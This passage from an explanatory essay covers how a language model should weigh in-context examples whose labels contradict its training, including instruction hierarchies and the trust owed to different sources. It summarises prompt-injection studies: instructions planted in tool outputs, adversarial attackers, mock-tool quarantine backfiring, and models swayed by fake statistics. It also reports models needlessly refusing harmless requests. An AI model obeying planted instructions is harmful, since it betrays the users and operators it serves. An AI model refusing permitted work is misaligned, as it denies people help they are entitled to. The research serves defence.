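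Merdes and colleagues explain that after one report, a listener's beliefs about the claim and about the source are no longer independent. A listener who keeps updating them separately gives later reports the wrong weight and may reach a different conclusion if the same reports arrive in a different order. A prompt presents all its examples together, so the ideal calculation treats them jointly and gives the same result in any order.

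The other model, by Olsson, also allows for a source that is reliably wrong, like a gauge with its "hot" and "cold" labels swapped. Such a source is as informative as a reliably correct one to anyone who knows about the fault. But a listener who is confident that a true claim is false may mistakenly infer that the person making it is systematically wrong, and then treat each repetition as further evidence against the claim. Merdes and colleagues regard this as a serious problem. In the same way, a language model with a strong but outdated belief could treat accurate examples as evidence for that belief.

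When a source is known to answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, its answer adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to the log odds that the answer is correct. That is 2.20 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 0 at 50%, and −1.39 at 20%. Real models can be far from this ideal. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Qwen model adopted wrong answers at similar rates from sources that were 20%, 50% and 90% reliable.

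### Examples that someone chose in order to teach

Users may also choose examples deliberately, which breaks independence in a more useful way. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) show that the likelihood, P(D | rule), should include how someone chose the examples. They distinguish between choosing at random without regard to the rule, choosing at random from the cases that fit the rule, and choosing to help the learner. A learner should take this into account even when the examples are identical, because it affects what they should infer.

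Suppose the shop sells kitchen goods and lighting in equal numbers, and we already know that the user wants reversed labels for kitchen goods. We don't know whether the reversal also covers lighting, including the desk lamp, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. The user then gives two reversed examples, both about kitchen goods.

| How the user chose the two examples | Odds that the reversal covers only kitchen goods |
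|---|---|
| At random from all reviews | 1 to 1 |
| At random from the reviews that the reversal covers | 4 to 1 |
| To teach the rule | 16 to 1 |

In the first case, two kitchen reviews are equally likely under either rule. In the second, a user whose reversal covered everything would have drawn two kitchen reviews only a quarter of the time. The third calculation takes one more step, using a pair of equations that *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) sets out compactly:

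P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the set of examples, h is the rule and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples, and is set to 1. The calculation starts with a learner who assumes that the user drew at random from the reviews that the reversal covers. After two kitchen reviews, this learner gives "everything" a probability of 0.2. After any other pair (kitchen then lighting, lighting then kitchen, or lighting twice), that probability would be 1. A teacher who meant "everything" would therefore pick two kitchen reviews with a probability of only 0.2/3.2, or one in sixteen, while a teacher who meant "kitchen goods only" would have to pick two kitchen reviews. If the user was teaching, the lamp review should probably get its ordinary label.

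Some evidence suggests that people do choose examples in this way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to move to a goal on a grid, either to collect a reward or to show a partner where the reward was. Those showing a partner took the more revealing path on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those collecting a reward. Ho and colleagues also explain that 2, 18 and 202 teach "even numbers" much better than 2, 2 and 2, which a beginner would take to mean "the number 2". *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) notes that chosen examples are most effective when the learner knows that someone chose them to teach.

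This knowledge can also mislead. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy in one container in front of ten-month-old infants, then hid it in another. When the adult had used cues that accompany teaching, such as calling the child's name, the infants were more likely to keep searching the first container, even though they had seen the toy go into the second. A model that assumes it is being taught could make a similar mistake. If a user pastes the first eight rows of a spreadsheet and none of them includes a lamp, the model could wrongly infer that the user left lamps out on purpose.

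A user's decision to give examples may itself be evidence of a reversed rule, since a user who wants ordinary labels has less need of them. If users with a reversed rule are ten times as likely as others to supply examples, the prior odds of a reversed rule rise from 1:999 to 10:999, and two flipped labels raise its probability to 0.78 instead of 0.27. The factor will be smaller where developers routinely include examples to specify the format.

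### What a written instruction is worth

An instruction can be as useful as many examples, but only if it applies to the task at hand. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures an instruction's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the learner's error by the same amount. In its simple numerical task, an ideal learner estimates five unknown quantities from noisy examples. A precise description was worth about 106 demonstrations when it was certain to be about the right task, but only 4.7 when there was a one-in-ten chance that it was about a different one.

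Extra precision hardly helped the doubtful description. A version with a hundredth of the precision was still worth 4.1 demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the learner can't tell whether the description applies, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the risk that it doesn't. Demonstrations can provide evidence of whether it applies. After 100 of them, the precise but doubtful description was worth another 83.5 demonstrations, averaged over cases where it did and didn't apply.

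Choosing between two labelling rules would take far fewer examples, usually only a few, but the same reasoning applies to a line in a prompt saying that the labels are reversed. If the line may be left over from an earlier project, the model shouldn't rely heavily on the line alone. A few reversed examples would show that it is current, and the model could then apply it confidently to cases the examples don't cover.

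### From probability to action

The best reading to act on is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from each possible error, weighted by their probabilities. This may not be the most probable reading. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rightly refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

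Let q be the probability that the user wants reversed labels. Let F be the loss if the model follows the examples and the user did not want that, and let K be the loss if the model keeps to ordinary labels and the user wanted reversed ones. Following has an expected loss of (1 − q) × F, and keeping to ordinary labels has an expected loss of q × K. The model should follow the examples when the first is smaller, which works out as:

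q > F / (F + K)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Suppose instead that the model is labeling a large batch of reviews for a report. If it wrongly reverses the labels, other people will act on the report, and fixing the mistakes will take ten hours. If it misses a real reversal rule, the user will notice, and redoing the work will take two hours. The threshold is then 10/12, or 0.83. Three flipped labels are just enough to pass it in the original two-way calculation, where they gave a probability of 0.87.

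The model can also ask the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* analyzes this option for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user or open the calendar. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than a wanted one, so it is the best option when the probability that the user wants the action falls between two thresholds. If asking causes a delay of A and always gets a true answer, the model should ask when q is between A/K and 1 − A/F. For example, if a question delays the report by half an hour, the model should ask when q is between 0.25 and 0.95. If the delay were longer than an hour and forty minutes, asking would never be the best choice.

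A note beside the answer is often cheaper than a question. Suppose it takes the user six minutes to read and, by exposing a mistake early, reduces the loss from either error to one hour. There are now five options:

| Probability that the user wants reversed labels | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Ordinary labels |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | Ordinary labels with a note |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Ask before labelling |
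| 0.60 to 0.99 | Reversed labels with a note |
| Above 0.99 | Reversed labels |

Under the calculation with three explanations, the model should reverse its labels and add a note if all eight examples are flipped, ask a question if seven are, and use ordinary labels if six are. A note is still sensible with six, because the user would want to know that the examples are unreliable, a benefit the figures leave out. If one spreadsheet error could have flipped all eight labels, the probability is about one half, so the model should ask. These recommendations assume that somebody reads the note. If the labels go straight into another program, the model can only alert the user by asking, and the wider range of 0.25 to 0.95 applies.

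Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. When the meaning of "negative" is uncertain, a model could likewise write "favourable" or "unfavourable", if the user's format allows it.

When the stakes are high, even an unlimited number of examples may not be enough. If a wrong reversal would waste 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold for following the examples without asking becomes 100/102, or 0.98. If attackers supply one in ten swapped sets, the probability that the user is sincere never exceeds 0.90, so the model should not follow the examples without asking, however many there are. Asking will help only if the answer comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

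### When nobody knows the priors

These numbers are invented, since no one knows whether one user in a thousand wants reversed labels or one in fifty. The exact rate matters less than it might seem, because evidence accumulates quickly. The table shows how many examples, all with flipped labels, it takes to make a swap more probable than standard labels.

| Prior odds of a swap | 5% error rate | 20% error rate | 30% error rate |
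|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 999 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 to 999,999 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

When examples are labelled carefully, two people whose prior odds differ by a factor of a thousand disagree by only two on how many examples should overturn the prior. The gap grows when labelling is careless, so estimating the error rate may be more useful than refining the prior.

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how far the examples should move it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separates this movement from the starting belief by measuring it as the final log odds minus the initial log odds. On that measure, a flipped label should move a sceptic as much as anyone else, provided they agree on the error rate.

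A more serious difficulty is that the calculation considers only the explanations on its list. Suppose "negative" means "no reply needed", and by coincidence this reverses six of the eight labels. The user has followed a rule perfectly, yet the calculation gives a 95% probability to random labelling because the real rule isn't on the list. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse an ideal learner that can adjust its explanations as well as choose among them. It mostly selects a familiar task when it has few examples, and shifts towards learning the task they show as their number grows. A few examples can therefore make its predictions worse by leading it to select the wrong familiar task, until further examples correct the error. More examples can also do harm, because a learner that does well by recognising a familiar task despite wrong labels will eventually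 start to fit the wrong labels.

One way to set priors for a long list is to penalise complexity, as *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) does in modelling how language models infer hidden structure from a prompt. More complex explanations start with lower log odds and need more evidence. This penalty is reasonable for rules that nobody has used before, but it would overrate the reversal, which is very simple to state but wanted by few users.

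Whoever sets the policy can avoid some of these difficulties by collecting users' answers to the model's questions about what they meant. If 150 of 200 users who sent eight flipped labels say they wanted the reversal, then q is about 0.75 for that kind of prompt. This estimate requires no prior or list of explanations, and it includes spreadsheet errors. It doesn't account for attackers, who would give the same answer as sincere users.

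## Who supplied the examples

Since an attacker can copy a sincere user's examples and answers, the model also has to consider where the examples came from. The eight reversed reviews might be in the user's message, a software company's template, an attached spreadsheet or a web page the model found in a search. Even if the labels are identical, the model has much better reason to follow them in some of these cases than in others.

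A source's authority and reliability both matter, and they are easy to confuse. A source has authority if it is entitled to decide what the task is, including which words to use as labels. It is reliable if what it supplies is likely to be correct.

The owner of a lighting shop has authority over how a model answers the shop's customers. Suppose the owner supplies six sample answers, and three of them give the wrong wattage for a bulb. The model should copy the samples' length and tone but not their wattages. Now suppose a web search finds a public collection of reviews that several careful people have rated from one to five stars. The ratings are excellent evidence of which reviews are favourable, but they give the model no reason to answer in stars when the user asked for words.

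The authority of whoever supplied the examples matters most when the examples set a convention. Even someone with a lot of control over the model, such as the owner of a shop that uses it, can't make a false claim true by putting it in the examples.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI instructs them to settle conflicts by a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the model, then instructions from users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the revision of February 2025, lists two lower levels, guidelines and untrusted text. Guidelines are defaults that OpenAI sets on matters such as tone, and developers and users can easily change them.

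Much of what a prompt might contain besides instructions is untrusted text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, quotes a rule that covers quoted text, data in formats such as JSON, file attachments, and tool outputs (the results of software the model runs, such as a search). By default, a model must treat any instructions in these as information rather than follow them. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, note that tool messages still have "no authority" in the version of 18 December 2025.

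Read literally, this rule could leave users' own examples with no authority, since people often put examples in quotation marks or JSON to separate them from the rest of the prompt. A more sensible reading is that the user gives an instruction by offering them as examples, and that instruction is outside the quotation marks. The rule would still apply to a review containing the sentence "label everything positive", because the reviewer has no authority over the task.

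*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also says that context alone can shift a model's defaults for tone and style, while only an explicit instruction from the user can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. Six curt sample replies should therefore be enough to make a model curt, but the misleading list of capital cities should not make it answer "Casablanca" for Morocco.

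The eight reviews fall between these cases. If the labels are a private convention, they resemble a choice of format, and the examples should be enough. But if someone else will read "negative" in the ordinary sense, truthfulness is at stake. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction because it keeps the change visible. That is also a good reason for the model to ask the user to confirm the reversal, or at least to mention it.

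Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for its Claude models, on 21 January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own answers. In the chapter *Understanding Principals*, Anthropic names three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic has the highest authority. Operators are the companies and individuals who build products on Claude. Claude gives them roughly the trust that an employee gives a manager, and they can extend the same trust to their users. Other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Claude should consider any instructions they contain but is not bound to follow them.

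Both companies' rankings would give similar results for most demonstrations. Anthropic relies more on judgement, and writes of the "treatment and trust" that each principal warrants. Trust can mean following someone's instructions or believing what they say. An employee will usually follow a manager's house style and believe what the manager says, but may still need to check a figure before sending it to a customer. Anthropic also says it may give Claude extra guidance on particular matters, including tool integrations, so the constitution need not contain every rule that applies to examples from a tool.

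Here is how the two rankings would apply to the eight reviews, with the judgements they leave to the model.

| Where the reversed reviews are | Standing | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's instructions | They outrank the user's examples | Whether the developer meant to set a rule for every user |
| In the user's own message | They carry the user's authority | Whether the user intended the reversal |
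| In a file that the user attached | Information, unless the user adopts it | Whether "use these as examples" covers the labels or only the format |
| On a web page that the model found | Information | Whether the labels are evidence about anything the user asked |

### Content and delegated authority

The third row depends on whether the user has delegated some authority to the file. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. Its example is a system that requires an assistant to consult an authenticated permission checker before carrying out a user's request. The assistant should obey the checker because whoever set up the system delegated that decision to it. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool's output.

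The same distinction applies to demonstrations. A developer might write, "Label each review as in the examples that the search tool returns." This gives the retrieved examples authority over the labels, so the model should follow them even if they reverse the usual meanings. They have no authority over anything else. If one of them ends by offering the customer a refund, the model still has no permission to offer refunds. Without the developer's sentence, the retrieved reviews are only content. Delegation also creates a risk, since anyone who can alter the store of examples gains the authority the developer gave it.

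McCauley and colleagues tested how well 32 model configurations follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. In some scenarios, a user asked for something that the system's instructions forbade. In others, the user set an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and the tool's output contained a conflicting instruction. On average, the models upheld the system's instructions against the user in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's task against the tool's output in 69.6%. In the second kind of scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

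The type of instruction also mattered. Models resisted 80.3% of the time when text in a tool's output told them to disclose information, but only 49.8% of the time when it told them to change the language, wording or layout of the answer. Stray demonstrations would mostly do the second kind of damage, by changing an answer's labels or form. However, these tests used explicit instructions. A list of labelled reviews may have a weaker effect, or a stronger one because it looks harmless.

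A detailed warning about instructions hidden in tool outputs raised average resistance to them from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely by model. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite's rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. A developer who relies on such a warning should therefore test it on the model they use.

### Training models to respect the ranking

Developers can also train a model to follow the ranking. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini. They define the policy in terms of the set of acceptable responses. Let B be the responses that the higher-ranking instructions still allow, and let C be the responses that satisfy the next instruction down:

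new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets

new B = B, otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless doing so would break a higher one. Suppose the developer allows only the answers "positive" and "negative", and the user then writes, "Reverse the usual labels." The model can follow both instructions by labeling the positive lamp review "negative". If a tool's output tells the model to answer in French, the model ignores that instruction because neither permitted answer is in French.

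This works because every party has stated a constraint. If the user supplies eight reversed reviews and no instruction, the model has to decide whether the user meant C to contain only "negative" or only "positive". A ranking can't help with this, because the model can apply it only once it knows what each party wants.

A ranking also does little to resolve a conflict between one user's instruction and the same user's examples, since both have the user's authority. Krishna Kumar, for instance, asked for the sentiment of film reviews and supplied inverted labels. Guo and colleagues used a second model to monitor the first, and its prompt included the rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. This rule might favour the examples, but only because they usually come after the instruction in the prompt.

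The training used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each task had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program that checked whether the response complied. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote a lower-ranking message to make the first model fail. It could test and revise the message a limited number of times. As the first model improved, the second needed harder attacks to succeed.

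Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a mishandled conflict and not a lack of skill. Across 16 tests, average compliance with the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. Attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

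The gains came with small losses elsewhere. The trained model's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons on ordinary chat questions, down from 71%. Compliance stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted.

A model can also learn to respect the ranking by refusing any request that looks suspicious, which makes it useless. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average compliance with the ranking was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Similarly, a model that ignored all examples in attached files would never follow a planted one, but it would also ignore real examples that a user had put in a spreadsheet. This kind of training therefore needs cases in which the model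 should follow the lower-ranking examples.

### When a lower rank increases trust

If models distrust tool outputs more than anything else in a prompt, a developer could protect a model by putting doubtful material in a tool output. Gros and Gleave tested this idea with models acting as judges, for example deciding whether an answer to a maths problem matched a reference answer. The attacker tried to get a favourable verdict for text that contained no solution. Gros and Gleave put this text either in the user's message or in the output of a mock tool, which the model had not really called.

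Gros and Gleave expected the mock tool to help. For each arrangement, an attacking model had seven turns to refine its text, and they then tried the best version on 60 new items. Across seven judging models and three tasks, they made 60 comparisons between arrangements with and without the tool. Attacks succeeded more often with the tool in 29 of them and less often in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference.

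The effect could be large. On the maths task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28% of the time when everything was in the user's message and 60% with the mock tool. A warning in the system prompt that the submission was untrusted cut the rate to 2% without the tool, but with the tool and similar warnings it was 63%.

Gros and Gleave suggest that training may be responsible. A search result or the output of a Python program is usually more accurate than the user or the model's memory, so a model trained on such cases may learn to treat whatever a tool returns as true. Many of the successful attacks exploited this by including a claim that someone had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave also argue that a message's role has to indicate both where the text came from and how far to trust it.

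This explanation fits the difference between authority and reliability. A model should usually accept a calculator's results but never follow instructions from it, yet a single ranking puts the calculator at the bottom for both authority and reliability. The experiment doesn't establish that training caused the effect, and the attacks were limited to one fixed text for all questions. The models also ran on their default settings. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and let it reason first, the success rate with the tool fell from 97% to 27%.

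Moving examples of unknown origin into a tool's output may give them more influence, even though it is supposed to give them less authority. Stating plainly where they came from may work better, but that also depends on the model. Across all the tasks, adding warnings made attacks clearly less successful in seven of 42 comparisons and more successful in three.

### Stated reliability

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they are told about a source's reliability. They gave three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) multiple-choice questions with four options, and added a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was the answer. The researchers chose that option without regard to whether it was right. The professor had the most influence, but even the dog raised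 the log odds of the named answer by at least 2 on average in Qwen and Gemma. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds by about seven.

In a further experiment with Qwen and Gemma, a predictor named one of the four options. The prompt stated that the predictor was right with probability r, and otherwise picked evenly among the three wrong options. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which here is r divided by (1 − r)/3, gives the correct change in log odds:

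change in log odds = ln(3r / (1 − r))

A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its choice should have no effect. Below 25%, its choice is evidence against the option it names, and at 0% it rules that option out. The table shows how often the models gave the named answer over 200 questions each.

| Stated accuracy | Correct change in log odds | Gemma gave the named answer | Qwen gave the named answer |
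|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0% | Rules it out | 73.2% | 79.1% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| 95% | +4.04 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| 100% | Settles it | 77.7% | 96.0% |

Both models moved towards the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong. Gemma hardly distinguished between that predictor and one described as always right. Both models could move away from an option, since they became less likely to choose one when the prompt said that a professor thought it was not the answer. With the predictor, they seem to have failed to work out what low accuracy implied, or to act on it.

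Other warnings had a limited effect. A suggestion attributed to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised the log odds of the named answer by about 0.44 on average. Placing a professor's or dog's opinion in a quoted passage with an explicit warning not to trust it reduced the opinion's influence by one or two units but left it well above zero.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues propose that rewarding a model for agreeing with hints during training could produce this behaviour. They trained a tiny model on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. Afterwards, the worthless source influenced it substantially. They could not check whether Qwen or Gemma had been affected in the same way, and results from models of two to four billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

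Still, a note such as "these labels are only 20% reliable" probably won't help a small model much. With two possible labels, a model would have to reverse them to use the note correctly, and Qwen and Gemma failed to do that. It would be safer to correct the labels first or leave the examples out.

How people state a claim can matter as well as who they are. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models of up to 30 billion parameters the same false claims in 19 styles. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, and reports of what somebody's brother believed were among the least. That difference is reasonable, but the models were also unusually receptive to claims phrased as if for a small child, which is no evidence of reliability.

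### The appearance of rigour

Most sources don't come with a stated accuracy, so a model has to judge them by what they supply. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models on this, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity (customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease), then gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the others, and the experimenters varied how that source supported its figure.

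In some versions, the dissenting source described a plausible method and gave valid statistics. In others, it described the same method but gave impossible statistics. For example, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customers reported a retention rate with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. A sample of that size would normally give a margin of nearly two points.

Pradhan and Goley measured the source's influence as follows:

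influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model kept to the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the dissenting figure. If the others average 82% and the dissenting analyst says 49%, an estimate of 60% scores 0.67. When nobody else agreed with the dissenting source, adding valid statistics to the description of its method increased its influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much, although they should have reduced the source's credibility or at best left it unchanged.

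When the models saw the claim alone and had to review its statistics, every model found the exact flaw at least 95% of the time for customer retention. The rate ranged from 20% to 97% for disease prevalence and never exceeded 23% for advertising. The finding that models ignore flaws they can detect is therefore strong for retention and mixed for disease, and it hardly applies to advertising.

Claude Opus 4.5 always identified the retention flaw when it saw the claim alone. In the conversation, it questioned the figure in 15.4% of its written reasoning, then endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

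Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to perform. They conclude that prompting only made models more sceptical of statistics in general, because models that trusted false statistics less also trusted valid ones less. This conclusion fits some models better than others. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.45 and that of valid ones by 0.30. For GPT-5.4, the falls were 0.22 and 0.04, which looks fairly selective. The checklist was unrealistic, since it required knowing in advance what might be wrong.

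Demonstrations can gain the same unearned credibility. If the eight reviews came with a note that three annotators had agreed on 99.9% of the labels, a model might rely on them more, even though eight reviews are too few to support that figure. Checking the examples in a separate step, before they enter the main prompt, would make better use of what models can detect. It would also raise false alarms, because all six models criticised every valid claim when Pradhan and Goley asked them to review it.

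### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

Even when examples come from someone with full authority, following them to the letter may not serve that person best. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this mathematically. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot knows only the orders. The probability of each order is

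P(order) ∝ exp(value of the order to the person / β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is close to zero, the person nearly always gives the best order. When it is very large, the orders are almost random.

One robot obeys every order, while another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever is best according to that estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the first. This is because it chooses the action with the highest expected value, and obeying the latest order is always an option, so it disobeys only when it expects a better result. Milli and colleagues show that the two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person does make mistakes, the second robot must sometimes disobey to do better than the first.

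Suppose a user has labelled 40 reviews under a reversed rule, mislabelled two of them by mistake, and now wants the model to produce a clean copy. Copying the labels literally would preserve both mistakes. A model that infers the rule from the other 38 reviews can correct them, as the user would surely want.

The advantage depends on having the right model of the person. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were unaware of some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the ones that mattered obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

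A language model could make the harmful mistake with the eight reviews. The user's old database might use "negative" to mean "no fault found", but a model that assumes users care only about ordinary English will take the labels for errors and change every one. A model that allows for unusual databases, private codes and other reasons it can't identify will be slower to change them.

This asymmetry is part of the case for erring towards obedience. Any model of what people want will leave something out, and a robot that doesn't know what its model leaves out will be overconfident when it disobeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them lean towards obeying.

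They also suggest a way for a robot to discover that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first several orders regardless and checks how often its own estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to do the same. A robot that estimates preferences from the orders alone should nearly always agree. If it often doesn't, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. A developer could do something similar with labels that users have confirmed. If a model would have "corrected" many of them, it shouldn't correct labels that nobody has confirmed.

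A robot that ignores prior beliefs about what people want has another advantage over one that uses them, because its actions stay the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. But ignoring the prior is a disadvantage with demonstrations, because a model needs the prior to identify a possible spreadsheet error when all eight labels are reversed.

The argument carries over best to conventions that users set for their own purposes, where they have authority and know what they want but may have expressed it badly. The argument also supports answering "Rabat" after a list of wrong capitals, because someone who asks for a capital usually wants the real one, even if the examples, taken literally, call for a wrong one.

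In other ways, the robot's situation is less like a prompt. The robot learns from a long series of orders, while a model may get only eight examples and never interact with the user again, so it has less chance to benefit from inference. The robot must either obey or disobey, but a language model can follow the examples and attach a note, which makes obedience less risky. The robot and the person also want the same outcome, and no one else is affected, whereas a clinic's reversed codes could harm a patient at another hospital. The clinic's authority over its own records doesn't entitle it to impose that risk.

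Milli and colleagues assume that the orders come from the person the robot serves. If the reviews with reversed labels come from a web page, a model that errs towards obedience should obey the user who asked for the search, and it has no obligation to follow the page's labels.

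## What models do when examples contradict their training

Anyone deciding when a model should defer to in-context examples needs to know what models do when the prompt doesn't say whether to trust the examples or their training. Experimenters usually test this by reversing the labels in the prompt without explanation and checking whether the model reverses its answers. Some models mostly follow the reversed labels, and others hardly respond to them. Studies also score the answers in different ways, which makes their results seem to disagree more than they do.

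### The first large flipped-label experiment

Most later work builds on the experiment by Wei and Zhou. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Each of the six tasks had two possible labels, and the tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 32 examples, 16 for each label. Wei and Zhou increased the share of flipped labels in steps from none to all.

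Only the labels in the prompt changed. The answer key kept the ordinary ones, so a low score means the model followed the examples. If every example calls praise "negative" and the model then calls a favourable review "negative", it has applied the rule correctly, but its answer counts as wrong. A model that followed the reversal perfectly would score 0%, one that guessed would score about 50%, and one that ignored the examples would keep its usual score. Models also make mistakes of their own, so one that scores 80% with ordinary examples would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

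OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels but 22.5% when every label was flipped, which means it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. PaLM's score fell as low as 31%. Small models' scores barely changed, and the GPT-3 models, including the largest with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. In the GPT-3 models, the flipped examples had weakened the ordinary rule but hadn't replaced it with the new one.

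When Wei and Zhou used unrelated labels instead, small models lost more accuracy than large ones, so the small models were weaker at learning mappings in general. But models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The difference was large in medium-sized models, which can learn to label favourable reviews "foo" but struggle to learn to label them "negative".

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better at learning unrelated labels, with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest model. Yet no version of Flan-PaLM fell below the level of guessing, even with every label flipped. Wei and Zhou concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn mappings but strengthens its reliance on the meanings of labels even more. That is plausible, because the training used ordinary label words, so following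 the examples and following the prior usually gave the same answer. (Symbol tuning, which trains models on arbitrary labels instead, tries to correct this.)

However, text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, overrode its prior most of the time. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always prevent override, and the details of the training probably matter. Wei and Zhou could not isolate the effect of instruction tuning in OpenAI's models because they didn't know whether the tuned and untuned versions had the same starting point. They also didn't know the sizes of the InstructGPT models. The clearest evidence that size matters comes from PaLM, because its three versions had the same training data.

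The experiment measures whether a model can override its prior. A high rate of override isn't necessarily good judgement, because even 32 flipped labels could come from a single spreadsheet error.

### Following the reversal with less confidence

Accuracy depends only on which label a model ranks first, so it can hide a lot of uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues recorded the probabilities that open models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families gave to each label, for every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so a high score in their results means that the model followed the examples.

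The models predicted flipped labels significantly better than chance. Kossen and colleagues say this contradicts the claim that small models don't change their predictions when labels are flipped. But the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off before the prompt was full. Larger models did not reliably narrow this gap in certainty. On film reviews, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was about a third of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter version, but on news topics the larger model had the larger gap.

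Two further tests suggest that the conflict with the prior caused the difficulty. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment about equally well, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues also gave models private messages between two members of the research team and asked which of the two had written each one. Almost all the models did better than chance, though none could have seen the messages in training.

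Kossen and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably keep doubting the labels, since the whole set might be a mistake. The instruction should have removed most of that doubt. It helped when there were few examples but eventually stopped helping as more were added. The researchers concluded that what a model learned in training has a lasting effect that examples cannot overcome.

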